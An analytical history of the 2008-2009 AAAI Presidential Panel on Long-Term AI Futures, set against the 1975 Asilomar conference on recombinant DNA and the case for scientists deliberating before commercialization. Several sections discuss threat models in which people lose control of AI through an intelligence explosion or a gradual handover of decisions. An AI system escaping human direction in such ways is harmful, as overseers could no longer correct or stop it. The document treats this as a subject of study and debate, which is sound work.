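# The AAAI Panel on Long-Term AI Futures (2008–2009) and the Case for Deliberating Before Commercialization

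## What was the AAAI panel on long-term AI futures?

The AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures was a group of 25 artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who considered, in 2008 and 2009, how their field might change society in the long run. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, commissioned the study. Its president at the time, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The members corresponded for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. By the end, they were optimistic about AI and largely sceptical that people would lose control of it. Horvitz and Selman summarized the findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), which they called an interim report.

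In 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar to agree on safety rules for gene splicing, and people who want scientists to face the dangers of a technology early still cite that meeting as a model. The 2009 panel chose the same site for a partly similar purpose. It met before companies had begun to spend heavily on general-purpose AI, so it is a useful case for studying whether early deliberation among scientists does what its supporters hope.

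### The charge

In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018), Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone, who both sat on the panel, call the AAAI the oldest scientific society for AI. Like other learned societies, it holds conferences and publishes journals but cannot license or forbid research, so the panel's decisions could take effect only by persuading people. Horvitz does not seem to have wanted much more than that at first. Grosz and Stone write that he intended "a largely field-internal reflection" on the state of AI.

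In the panel's terms of reference, which are still on its website, the AAAI asked the panelists to consider what successes AI might have and when, including machines that match or exceed human abilities, and how such successes might affect society. It wanted them to look at legal, ethical and economic questions and at how people's relationships with computers might change. It also asked them to review and respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The AAAI further asked whether researchers should have guidelines for their own work and whether policies should constrain how autonomous systems behave, so limits on research were a possible outcome from the start.

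The AAAI's wording was slightly slanted. It promised a report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", so the panel had to both find out whether the anxieties were justified and answer the people who had them. Horvitz was open about the second job. He told the New York Times, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that he and his colleagues would eventually have to issue a statement because a growing number of people were alarmed about intelligent machines. He compared the ideas then circulating among technologists to the Rapture.

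In September 2007 about 600 people filled the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco for the second annual Singularity Summit. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reports that the speakers' questions included whether a superintelligent machine would turn the whole Earth into computing material. The book *The Singularity Is Near* was selling and a film of it was on the way, and Horvitz and Selman mention both. Some panelists thought that the sense of urgency around their study came from non-experts like those at the summit.

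The panel had three focus groups. David McAllester chaired the one on pace, concerns, control and guidelines, which covered the possibility of losing control of AI. Milind Tambe's group covered the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz's covered ethical and legal challenges.

### Intelligence explosion, singularity and loss of control

The terms of reference cite two writers, I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, whose ideas people often conflate. Good, a British statistician, proposed the *intelligence explosion* in 1965. Designing machines takes intelligence, so if people build a machine that is better at it than they are, that machine can design one better than any they could have designed. The new machine can design a better one still, and so on. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which convened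 the 2007 summit under an earlier name), compares this process to a snowball that starts rolling once AI passes some threshold and leaves human abilities far behind. But if the difficulty of each improvement rises faster than the machines' ability, the process slows down and stops.

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the term *singularity* for the moment when people create machines smarter than themselves and change becomes so rapid that, in his words, the "human era will be ended". Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the author of *The Singularity Is Near*, uses the word for a future he looks forward to, with much longer lives and great wealth. Many writers treat "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms, but the intelligence explosion Good described is a mechanism that might bring about Vinge's singularity, a turning point in history.

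*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. It could follow from an intelligence explosion but doesn't have to. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a memo in which he looked back on the panel, Horvitz (2014) noted that people who speculate about loss of control have imagined both a fast route, through a singularity, and "a slow, insidious course of refinement". If Good's argument is weak, that is a reason to doubt only the fast route.

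### AI in 2008–2009

The researchers on the panel did not think AI was advancing rapidly. Horvitz and Selman called its progress "relatively graceful" and wrote that AI scientists openly described the pace as somewhat disappointing compared with earlier hopes. When news of the Asilomar meeting came out, the investor Chris Dixon commented that the AI researchers he knew were "embarrassed by the lack of progress", a remark that Gizmodo reprinted.

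Much of the difficulty was in getting machines to cope with situations their designers had not foreseen. Horvitz (2008) made this the theme of his AAAI presidential address, *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*. He wanted the field to move beyond "closed-world" methods, which work where a designer can list in advance everything that matters. About five years after the panel, Selman singled out perception in *Intelligence Explosion*. Researchers had spent decades on reasoning and planning programs, assuming that something else would give the machine a description of its surroundings, but nothing did. Robots could not really see or hear. Selman said, for example, that Stanley, the self-driving car that fellow panel member Sebastian Thrun entered in a desert race in 2005, drove "blind". Many researchers had also moved away from neural networks, the technique behind nearly all of today's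 leading AI systems.

Companies were still using AI, and Horvitz and Selman saw them adopting it faster than before, sometimes on a large scale. Toolkits were bringing sophisticated methods to developers outside the research community. But each system did one job. The New York Times, looking for striking examples in the summer of 2009, found a robot that could open doors and find a socket to recharge itself, and a program by Horvitz that asked patients about their symptoms and answered with sympathy ("Oh no, sorry to hear that"). No large company was trying to build a general AI, able to do most of what people can do, so none was racing a rival to build one.

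That changed within a few years. DeepMind started in London in 2010 with general AI as its aim, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Large firms then began to compete for people who could build such networks. OpenAI was founded in December 2015. By the time of his talk, Selman could point to Google, Facebook and Baidu and to commercial interest "at a scale never seen before in our field".

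### The meeting, and the final report

The AAAI convened the panel in 2008. Horvitz and Selman wrote that "several months" of discussion by email and telephone preceded the meeting, but they did not give a starting month. The panel met in person on the weekend of 21–22 February 2009. The New York Times gave the date as 25 February, and later accounts that rely on the newspaper may repeat that date. The AAAI's caption to the group photograph and Horvitz's page on the study, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, both give 21–22 February, and the organizers are the better authority. The photograph shows 19 of the 25 members, so several seem to have taken part only remotely.

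The meeting was private, and outsiders learned little about it until July. On Wednesday, 15 July, the chairs and six other members gave a public briefing at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pasadena. The conference allotted them an hour (IJCAI, 2009, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*). The newspaper's article on 25 July said a report was due later in the year, and the interim report came out in August.

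Horvitz and Selman wrote that the final report "has not yet been issued" and that in the meantime they were offering background and a high-level summary of several findings. Three years later the text reappeared in a book about the singularity, as Horvitz and Selman (2012), in *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, with the same sentence in its abstract. Publishers reprint old abstracts unchanged, so the repetition is weak evidence that the final report was still unissued, but later references more strongly suggest that it never appeared. In his 2014 memo Horvitz referred readers only to the AAAI's web page on the panel, and he did so again in a talk on his follow-up project, Horvitz (2016), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. Grosz and Stone, who as members would have known of a final report, sent their readers to the same page in 2018. In 2026 the AAAI still offers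 two documents there, the chairs' interim report and the slides from Pasadena.

The panel almost certainly never published a final report, though someone may still have a draft. Its reasoning is hard to judge because all that remains is a few pages by the chairs, some slides, and what members told journalists or wrote years later. Horvitz and Selman described the panel's overall leanings, but usually not the arguments behind them or who disagreed.

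### The 1975 conference and the chairs' comparison

The 1975 conference grew out of a single planned experiment. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the US National Institutes of Health a few months after the conference, recounts its origins in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague objected that the hybrid might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg put off that part of the work. Over the next two years other researchers found that an enzyme called EcoRI left sticky ends when it cut DNA, so that pieces from different organisms would join. After hearing of this in June 1973, participants at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the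 hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee in July 1974 asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily hold off from two kinds of experiment. The first was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins that their strains did not already have. The second was linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another) or to the DNA of other viruses.

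This moratorium lasted until about 150 molecular biologists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. They debated how dangerous each class of experiment was and how to contain the organisms, either through laboratory design or by using strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They agreed, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarizes it, that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. On the last morning Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, asked for a show of hands on a sentence declaring that work should continue with safeguards and that "the pause is over", and most participants raised their hands. Around noon they accepted the organizers' provisional statement, with four or five people against. The next day an NIH advisory committee adopted it as interim rules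 for federally supported laboratories. In 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, which it did not substantially relax until the end of 1978. The public dispute continued after the agreement, and Fredrickson describes years of town meetings, lawsuits and bills in Congress.

Horvitz and Selman said they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", though they also liked the association with the biologists' 1975 meeting there. Both meetings concerned the social responsibility of scientists, and the chairs hoped to produce a report as crisp and digestible as the biologists' had been, for scientists and the public alike. But they added that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had met during a moratorium to address fast-moving developments that needed an urgent answer, while AI researchers in 2009 were under no moratorium and saw no emergency. Selman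 later recalled a general sentiment that the field's development called for careful study, with "no high urgency for immediate action".

As a description of 2009 this seems fair. The biologists could name the experiments that frightened them, and some of those experiments were months away or already under way. The 2009 panel faced nothing comparable. But the contrast the chairs drew was mostly one of pace, which can change. In a later talk, Selman made a comparison that would still hold if it did. He noted that recombinant DNA put laboratory staff and the population at immediate risk, and that physical containment and a ban on certain experiments did much to address that risk. AI offered no equivalent safeguards. He thought researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying techniques, since face recognition already existed and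 self-driving cars needed the same autonomy as a drone.

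## What is the claim that scientists should deliberate before commercialization?

Paul Berg, who led the organizers of the 1975 conference, made the claim in a September 2008 *Nature* essay, *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured*. Grace (2015) quotes its closing lines in *The Asilomar Conference*. Berg thought the conference held a lesson for all of science. When new knowledge or a young technology worries people, he wrote, scientists at publicly funded institutions should "find common cause with the wider public" about how to regulate it, as early as possible. Once corporate scientists dominate the research, "it will simply be too late".

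In this passage, Berg thinks action comes too late once corporations dominate, not when a few firms become interested. He also wanted scientists to reach agreement with the public, which is harder than reaching agreement with one another. Many people who cite the 1975 conference as a model mean something looser, academic-first deliberation, in which researchers discuss a technology's risks and rules before commercialization (the stage at which firms with a financial stake do, fund or direct much of the leading research). The astronomer Martin Rees had made a milder point about commerce in 2003. He thought a voluntary consensus like that of 1975 had become far harder to reach because the research community was much larger and commercial pressure had sharpened competition within it.

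### Berg's two reasons for acting early

In a 2011 interview that Grace excerpts, Berg recalled how commercialization ended the political fight over gene splicing. He said that critics kept attacking the NIH's guidelines after 1976 and that Congress set out to prohibit the research. A senator from Arkansas told his colleagues that he had never got through high-school chemistry but believed this was the most dangerous work ever undertaken in the country. Then Genentech, a company built on gene splicing, appeared and issued stock, and "the whole thing disappeared".

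His chronology is slightly imprecise. Genentech was founded in April 1976, before the fight in Congress, and first sold shares to the public in October 1980, about two years after the NIH began relaxing its rules. But newspapers had been writing about insulin from bacteria since 1974, which may have been enough to make a ban look foolish. Commercial promise had still helped to save Berg's field from a law that would have stopped it. The 2008 warning seems to extend this observation, since money could also defeat a law that scientists think wise.

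In 2009, Berg spoke to the New York Times about the AI researchers' meeting and gave a different reason for acting quickly. He worried about waiting until "the sides become entrenched", as they had over genetically modified food, after which people "talk right past each other". The newspaper did not quote him on corporations.

These reasons often apply together, but either can apply without the other. Berg told Grace about several conferences on embryonic stem-cell research where the participants could not agree on anything because they were really arguing about when life begins. In his account, companies had nothing to do with that hardening of opinion. Firms can also take over a line of research about which the public has no opinion. Someone who fears entrenchment should look at public opinion to judge how much time is left, while someone who fears corporate dominance should look at who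 employs the leading researchers. Talking openly with the public might prevent entrenchment, but it would do little about corporate dominance unless it led to rules that firms later had to follow.

### How strong is the claim?

Early deliberation might be helpful, necessary or sufficient for governing a technology well, and admirers of the 1975 Asilomar conference tend to switch between these claims without distinguishing them.

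The claim that deliberating before commercialization helps means that it leads to better rules or better research habits than there would have been otherwise. This is a modest claim but hard to prove, because nobody can observe how the 1970s would have gone without the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA.

The defensible version of the "too late" claim is that early deliberation is necessary if a society wants rules before the first serious harm. Taken literally, the claim is false, because the United States began to require evidence that new drugs were safe in 1938, when companies had been selling medicines for generations and no early conference of pharmacologists had prepared the way. However, Congress passed that law after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people. How much it matters to have rules first depends on the harm. Grace points out that nobody can easily recall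 a pathogen once it is loose, so researchers have few chances to learn by failing.

People rarely say outright that early deliberation is sufficient, but they imply it when they describe the 1975 conference as the moment when biologists solved the problem. The biologists had help from the NIH, which paid for the vast majority of gene-splicing projects and could withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* goes further, arguing that researchers' voluntary moratoria have rarely if ever been enough, especially once a powerful technology leaves the laboratory. One of its examples is the polygraph. Scientists helped keep it out of most courtrooms, but by 1983 American employers outside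 the federal government were using it in more than a million tests a year.

### Independence, foresight and uptake

The argument that scientists should deliberate before commercialization, and not merely soon or often, assumes that people without commercial stakes judge risk better, that they can already see the risk, and that the norms they set will later bind firms.

Good evidence for the independence premise would be cases where academic and company scientists looked at the same hazard and the academics came closer to the truth. Owning no shares in a product doesn't show that academics are independent, because they have other things to lose. Grace found that Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer, all prominent in the events around 1975, had each remarked that colleagues thought their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Robert Pollack, whose telephone call first made Berg hesitate,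 said he would probably have rationalized his worries away if his own work had been affected. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) quotes Francis Black of Yale's medical school, who told a smaller meeting on tumour viruses at Asilomar in 1973 that even five or ten deaths "might be a small price" for the lives that cancer research would save.

Academics also lost something by holding back, even without a market. While Berg's laboratory kept its hybrid DNA out of bacteria, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) went ahead with other genes, and they are now the legal inventors of the technique. So the premise has to be that academics are biased, but less so than firms. That is plausible, but the 1975 conference gives little evidence for it, because few company scientists then knew enough to offer a rival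 judgement.

Scientists trying to foresee dangers may worry about one that never arrives or miss one that does. Supporters of early deliberation would need cases where researchers identified a real hazard well before it was imminent, and the 1975 conference is not one of them. David Baltimore, another of the organizers, told Grace that participants had spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with what was already possible. He also knew of nobody who had predicted the efficient new methods of gene splicing. The biologists responded quickly and responsibly to a surprise, which is admirable but doesn't show that scientists can foresee dangers far in advance.

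The uptake premise looks strongest in the 1970s. According to Baltimore, everyone in the industry obeyed every recommendation of the NIH's advisory committee, although companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines and many people expected them to. Berg thought industry conformed better than almost any academic centre. Companies could afford secure buildings, and they had reason to comply because people living near their plants could picket them. They also needed help with the technique. For the first five or ten years, most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood it, and Berg's department ran a programme to teach their scientists. Companies that learned the technique from the people who had written the rules probably learned some of the rules too.

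Still, this was an easy test of whether early norms bind firms, because the rules loosened within a few years and public anger threatened companies more than the cost of compliance did. A better test would be a case in which obeying meant giving up a valuable product or losing a race to a rival that did not obey.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that puts the foresight and uptake premises in conflict. While a technology is young, people could easily change its course, but they do not know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are plain, many people, firms and other technologies depend on it, so change has become slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the most serious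 problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

Scientists have more influence if they deliberate early, but they know less then than they would if they waited. Advice to act "as early as possible" ignores this lack of knowledge. Supporters of academic-first deliberation need a period in which researchers already see the risk and firms do not yet resist the remedy. Such a period may not exist, since the technology may become profitable before anyone understands what is wrong with it.

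Gene splicing did have a period when scientists could usefully deliberate before commercialization, but it was short, as we can see by imagining the 1975 conference at an earlier or later date. In November 1969 James Shapiro, Jonathan Beckwith and their colleagues at Harvard isolated a single bacterial gene and warned the public about genetic manipulation of human beings. If biologists had met that winter, they would have been free to set rules, but they would probably have talked about eugenics. Berg's student Janet Mertz did not start on the experiment that later caused the alarm until December 1970. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made in bacteria. Biologists meeting then would have known from experience that most of the feared organisms were harmless, and if they had found a real danger, they would have had to negotiate with companies that had a product to defend. In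 February 1975 the worrying experiments were already feasible, the NIH backed the rules with its funding, and industry was still learning the technique.

Collingridge thought forecasts of a technology's social effects were too unreliable to build policy on. He recommended decisions that people could easily correct when they turned out to be wrong, rather than trying to find the right moment. The NIH guidelines partly followed this approach, since they included a provision for amendment, and the NIH has since modified them nearly thirty times. This provision may be the most useful thing for other fields to copy from the biologists, because rules that can be amended require less foresight than fixed rules.

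But correcting the rules later works only if the first mistake is survivable, and whoever has power when the rules are amended will influence the result. Yi argues that the political push for deregulation and private ownership contributed to the relaxation of the guidelines. Evidence of safety at the time also supported relaxing them. I see no good way to separate the two influences from this one case, because the committee would have loosened the rules whether it was yielding to industry or following the data.

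### What the biologists of 1975 got right and wrong

Katja Grace wrote her study as a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know whether the conference was a fair precedent for preparing for AI. She interviewed Berg and Baltimore, among others. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the study, cautions that nobody had independently checked the study's basic conclusions, several of which are openly her own judgement.

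The people who feared the new organisms were wrong in their main prediction. Berg told Grace that over several years biologists made a huge number of recombinants and "nothing of any serious consequences happened". Microbes in nature also turned out to take up foreign DNA all the time, so splicing genes across species was less novel than it had seemed. The strains of *E. coli* that had been disabled for safety were hardier than biologists believed. Participants were right, though, that the dangers would look smaller as evidence came in and that the rules would relax accordingly.

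I think the false alarm counts only a little against those who urged caution. Many of them never said that disaster was more likely than not, and a small chance of an epidemic can justify a pause of several months. Grace rightly points out that, even so, those who had put the risk lower made the better prediction. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better in 1975, and Grace found no strong argument for safety that those predecessors had overlooked.

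It is less clear whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace asks us to suppose that organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and that strict procedures halve the chance. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the procedures remove half of the harm. If the first one to escape would destroy civilization, they delay the disaster by about a month. In that case it would have been better to stop the research. Grace doubts that the participants would have stopped because of a shared feeling that the risk was moderate, since many of them wanted to get on with their experiments and some thought that nobody should ever constrain science. The conference is therefore fairly good evidence that scientists can agree on rules and follow them, but it gives little reason to think that the rules they choose will protect anyone.

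Gene splicing had drawn in scientists from other fields with no training in handling microbes, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. The clearest benefit of the guidelines was that they forced these newcomers to learn, a benefit that didn't depend on foresight. But Baltimore thinks worry about engineered weapons probably drew attention away from natural pathogens, which he still considers more likely to be used as weapons.

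### How far ahead of commerce was the 1975 conference?

The conference is supporters' best example of academic-first deliberation, but it preceded commercialization by less than is usually suggested. In 1969, Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, proposed that bacteria carrying animal genes could produce human hormones in bulk. In 1973, John Morrow, a student in Berg's laboratory, worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria, which transcribed it into RNA. When a newspaper report on this work mentioned insulin for diabetics in May 1974, Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, saw its commercial potential and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent.

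Cohen submitted his invention disclosure on 24 June 1974. A month later, *Science* published the letter calling for the moratorium, with Cohen and Boyer among the signatories. Stanford filed the patent application in November, while the moratorium was in force.

Berg knew about the patent application before the conference. In January 1975 Morrow wrote to Berg, baffled that the university did not count him as an inventor and insisting that the patent should not restrain other scientists. Yi describes a discussion in Berg's office that February about whether Stanford should abandon the patent, transfer it elsewhere or carry on, and Stanford carried on. The historian Matthew Cobb has argued that Berg feared publicity would derail the talks on safety. At the conference Robert Helling, another of Cohen's co-authors, asked Cohen about the application, and Cohen refused to discuss it. Most participants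 seem not to have known about it. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) notes that company representatives also attended. One of the companies was Eli Lilly, a major producer of insulin.

Taken literally, Berg's claim survives this, because he said scientists should deliberate before corporations dominate a field, and no company dominated gene splicing in 1975. The premise that academic scientists are independent of commercial interests is harder to defend. Two of the scientists who called for restraint were named as inventors on a pending patent for the technique, and most of the others couldn't take that into account because they didn't know. Cohen's defence was that the university had taken the initiative, that he would gain nothing personally, and that private firms would otherwise profit from public research. He may well have been sincere, but his university still had a commercial stake, and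 universities have become much more active in patenting since then. One person's career can also include both academic and corporate science, as Boyer's did when he co-founded Genentech fourteen months after the conference.

In 1976 Cohen also said that Stanford would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of a licence. If that had worked, a commercial interest would have led companies to adopt the guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that it worked, and the best-known breach happened at a university. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid, without realizing that the NIH had approved the plasmid but not yet certified it. His group found out on 4 February but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young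 scientists racing for insulin "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Genentech, meanwhile, lawfully avoided the strictest rules. Those rules covered natural genes from higher organisms, so the company had chemists build an artificial gene. Arthur Riggs, who worked with those chemists, later said that the controversy had changed the plan. This was a kind of uptake, since the rules moved a firm away from the experiments that worried people. But the independence premise relies on academics, and it was academics who broke the rules while pursuing a commercial prize.

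### Who should deliberate?

Some critics object to scientists governing themselves at any stage, so the timing matters less to them. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, concedes that self-regulation may win public acquiescence and preserve scientists' autonomy for a while, but he thinks it has eventually bred distrust. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how this might happen. Experts narrow the questions to the risks they know best, expect everyone else to defer to them, and blame any remaining dissent on ignorance, when opponents often understand the facts but have different ideas about how to live with the technology.

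The biologists did narrow the questions. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people, many of them young Europeans with Nazi eugenics in mind, argued until midnight about the ethics of Berg's planned experiment. Berg wanted to discuss health hazards but got no chance to speak, according to John Lear's *Recombinant DNA* (1978), as quoted in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025). By 1975 the agenda was closer to what he wanted. Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses. The organizers had briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer of MIT, who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but decided against it. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, wasn't there either. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote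 a history of the controversy, complained that commercial uses had been left out too.

Berg and Baltimore replied that the conference succeeded *because* they kept it to scientific questions, and they cited the failed stem-cell meetings as evidence of what happens otherwise. About fifteen journalists took part in the discussions on the same terms as the scientists, so the meeting was not secret. I find this persuasive as a defence of what they did in three and a half days. It does not answer the complaint that the excluded questions had no comparable meeting of their own, or that the people who chose the exclusions stood to benefit from them.

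Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers some evidence that the public could have handled those questions. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines in June 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a special hearing on gene splicing at Harvard and MIT. A review board made up mostly of non-scientists then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. In February 1977 the city adopted an ordinance that went beyond the federal requirements, with a biohazards committee and regular inspections. So many biotechnology companies still came that the city was nicknamed Genetown. The process began two months after Genentech's founding, which was early by Berg's standard, and it came much closer to his "common cause with the wider public" than anything the scientists had done at Asilomar.

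Even at the conference, outsiders influenced the result. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg to ask for a place, spoke on the last evening about the legal liability that scientists and their institutions might face if their research hurt someone. Berg recalled that some of the scientists turned pale, and that people who had been ready to carry on as they liked now felt they could not leave without recommending something.

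## What did the panel conclude about loss of control?

The panel as a whole doubted that people would lose control of AI systems on a large scale, or that an intelligence explosion or singularity was coming. Horvitz and Selman reported this in one sentence of the interim report. Most of what outsiders know about the panel's thinking on control comes from that sentence, the two or three paragraphs around it, and some remarks that members made to journalists and colleagues, so small differences in wording matter.

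### The sceptical verdict

McAllester's focus group started with lay people's fears. It thought that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the many ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI. Horvitz and Selman divided the radical outcomes into utopias, such as Kurzweil's singularity, and catastrophes, such as the robots that escape human control in novels and films. They wrote that both frighten people because both involve drastic change, often through a loss of control.

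The group then suggested telling people and organizations about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes". It wanted scientists to explain why they were comfortable, describe how AI could improve people's lives, and focus attention on shorter-term problems that people could act on. The chairs' definition of radical outcomes includes the long lives and great wealth that Kurzweil predicted, so the panel was calling those hopes unlikely as well as the dangers. Critics have read the advice as a statement about dangerous machines.

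The panel's claim was weaker than "AI is safe". The chairs described "overall" scepticism, which suggests that most members were sceptical but not how many disagreed. They gave no probability, and a "low" likelihood of catastrophe could be one in twenty or one in a million, which would call for very different policies. They also gave no dates, so it is unclear whether the panel thought loss of control unlikely by 2030 or unlikely ever. And they wrote only of "large-scale" loss of control, which does not rule out smaller cases, such as a program that does costly damage before its owners stop it.

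Attendees were a little more specific with the New York Times, which reported that they generally discounted "highly centralized superintelligences" and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet. Both are sudden, dramatic ways for people to lose control. The interim report does not discuss a gradual loss, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. Horvitz and Selman did mention "a natural increase of reliance on automation", which is presumably how a gradual loss would begin, but only as one of the trends that made their study timely.

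### Research the panel wanted anyway

Despite its scepticism, the panel shared a sense that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". To verify a program, an engineer states a property it must have, for example that a signalling system never lets two trains onto the same stretch of track. The engineer then proves that no sequence of inputs can violate the property. This works well when the engineer can describe in advance everything the program will meet. An AI system is harder to verify because it must act in surroundings its designers did not foresee, a difficulty that Selman singled out about five years later. If the system also learns, its behaviour can change after the engineer has checked it.

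The panel's request for verification research is in tension with its advice to reassure the public. If researchers cannot yet say what a complex system might do, they have limited grounds for ruling out particular behavior. The panel may have thought that minor surprises were likely and a takeover was not, which would be consistent. But a reader would need to know why methods that could not rule out the surprises were good enough to rule out the takeover.

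Some panelists also recommended research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different classes of accelerating intelligence. Horvitz and Selman thought this technical work would improve understanding of how likely such events were and how they might turn out. These panelists evidently considered the likelihood an open question, although in the next paragraph of the interim report the group recommends that scientists tell outsiders it was low.

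The panel was right that the phrase needed defining. Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), by the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow, discussed the panel. In a comment, a reader claimed to have proved both that a machine could design a more intelligent one and that it could not. If intelligence means the set of problems a machine can solve given unlimited time, the designer is always at least as intelligent as its creation, because it could simulate the creation step by step. If speed counts, the argument fails, because a slow machine can design a fast one. The commenter then imagined a series of computers, each a million times faster than the last and needing a million times more computation to design, and pointed out that the series could go on indefinitely.

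A variation on his example shows why the different classes matter. Suppose each machine is ten times as fast as the one that designed it, and the first redesign takes a year.

- If each redesign takes five times as much computation as the one before, the second redesign takes six months and the third takes three. The whole endless series would be over within two years, unless physical limits stopped it.
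- If each redesign takes ten times as much, every one lasts a year. Machines become ten times faster annually, which is very rapid but steady.
- If each takes twenty times as much, the redesigns last one, two, four and then eight years, and ten of them take more than a thousand years.

People might call any of these an intelligence explosion, but only in the first would events move too fast for any human response. The disagreement is therefore largely about how steeply the difficulty of improving AI rises compared with the gain from each improvement, a question researchers could study. *What could we do about intelligence explosion*, a later set of slides that quotes the panel's request, similarly calls for more concrete mechanisms and for models of how much each resource matters.

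### Twenty years or a thousand

The interim report doesn't estimate when machines might match people. Advancing Technologies' *Artificial Intelligence Update 28* (2009), a blogger's summary of a New Scientist article on the panel, reports that some panelists thought human-level AI could take 1,000 years and others thought 20. The summary is second-hand and a little careless, since it describes the panelists as including ethical and legal scholars, whereas Horvitz and Selman called them leading AI researchers. Still, the figures are so striking that the blogger probably didn't misread them. Even an estimate of 1,000 years implies that human-level AI is possible.

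The panelists' estimates of how long human-level AI would take differed by a factor of fifty, so they could not all have been comfortable for the same reason. A member who expected to wait 1,000 years could leave the problem to distant descendants, but one who expected human-level AI by about 2029 needed some other reason, such as a belief that such machines would be easy to control or would not improve themselves.

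McAllester, who chaired the focus group on control, was very uneasy. He told Fortnow that the singularity would definitely come eventually and could come in the next couple of decades. He expected two milestones. One was "operational sentience", when people would be able to converse easily with computers. They would notice it first when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. The other was the "AI chain reaction", in which a computer would improve itself and the improved version would do the same. He thought machines would need the chain reaction before they could do everything that people can. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a Pittsburgh newspaper in which he called the singularity inevitable and an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

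Horvitz was somewhere in between. He told an interviewer that expecting one of his virtual receptionists to lead to something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But when the interviewer asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, and that he had mixed feelings.

None of this appears in the interim report, apart from the word "overall". The audience at the Pasadena briefing, which introduced the panel's results to the rest of the field, may not have heard McAllester's view either. The speakers listed in IJCAI's programme included Tambe and Waltz, who chaired the other two focus groups, but not McAllester, who had led the discussion of control. He may have had other plans that week.

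### Why were the panelists comfortable?

Horvitz and Selman relayed the recommendation that scientists explain why they were comfortable, but did not give an explanation themselves. They wrote that participants had reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion, but not what participants thought was wrong with them. Participants had also reviewed attempts to set principles for autonomous systems, which the chairs compared to Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. Readers have to infer the argument from hints, and it seems to rest on three main grounds: progress had been slow, nobody was building a self-improving machine, and the warnings came from futurists and fiction.

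Slow progress is the explanation best supported by the text. If AI kept advancing at its disappointing pace, human-level machines were a long way off, and losing control of them was even further off. That pace was reasonable evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about the next few decades, because a field can speed up suddenly when someone supplies a missing part.

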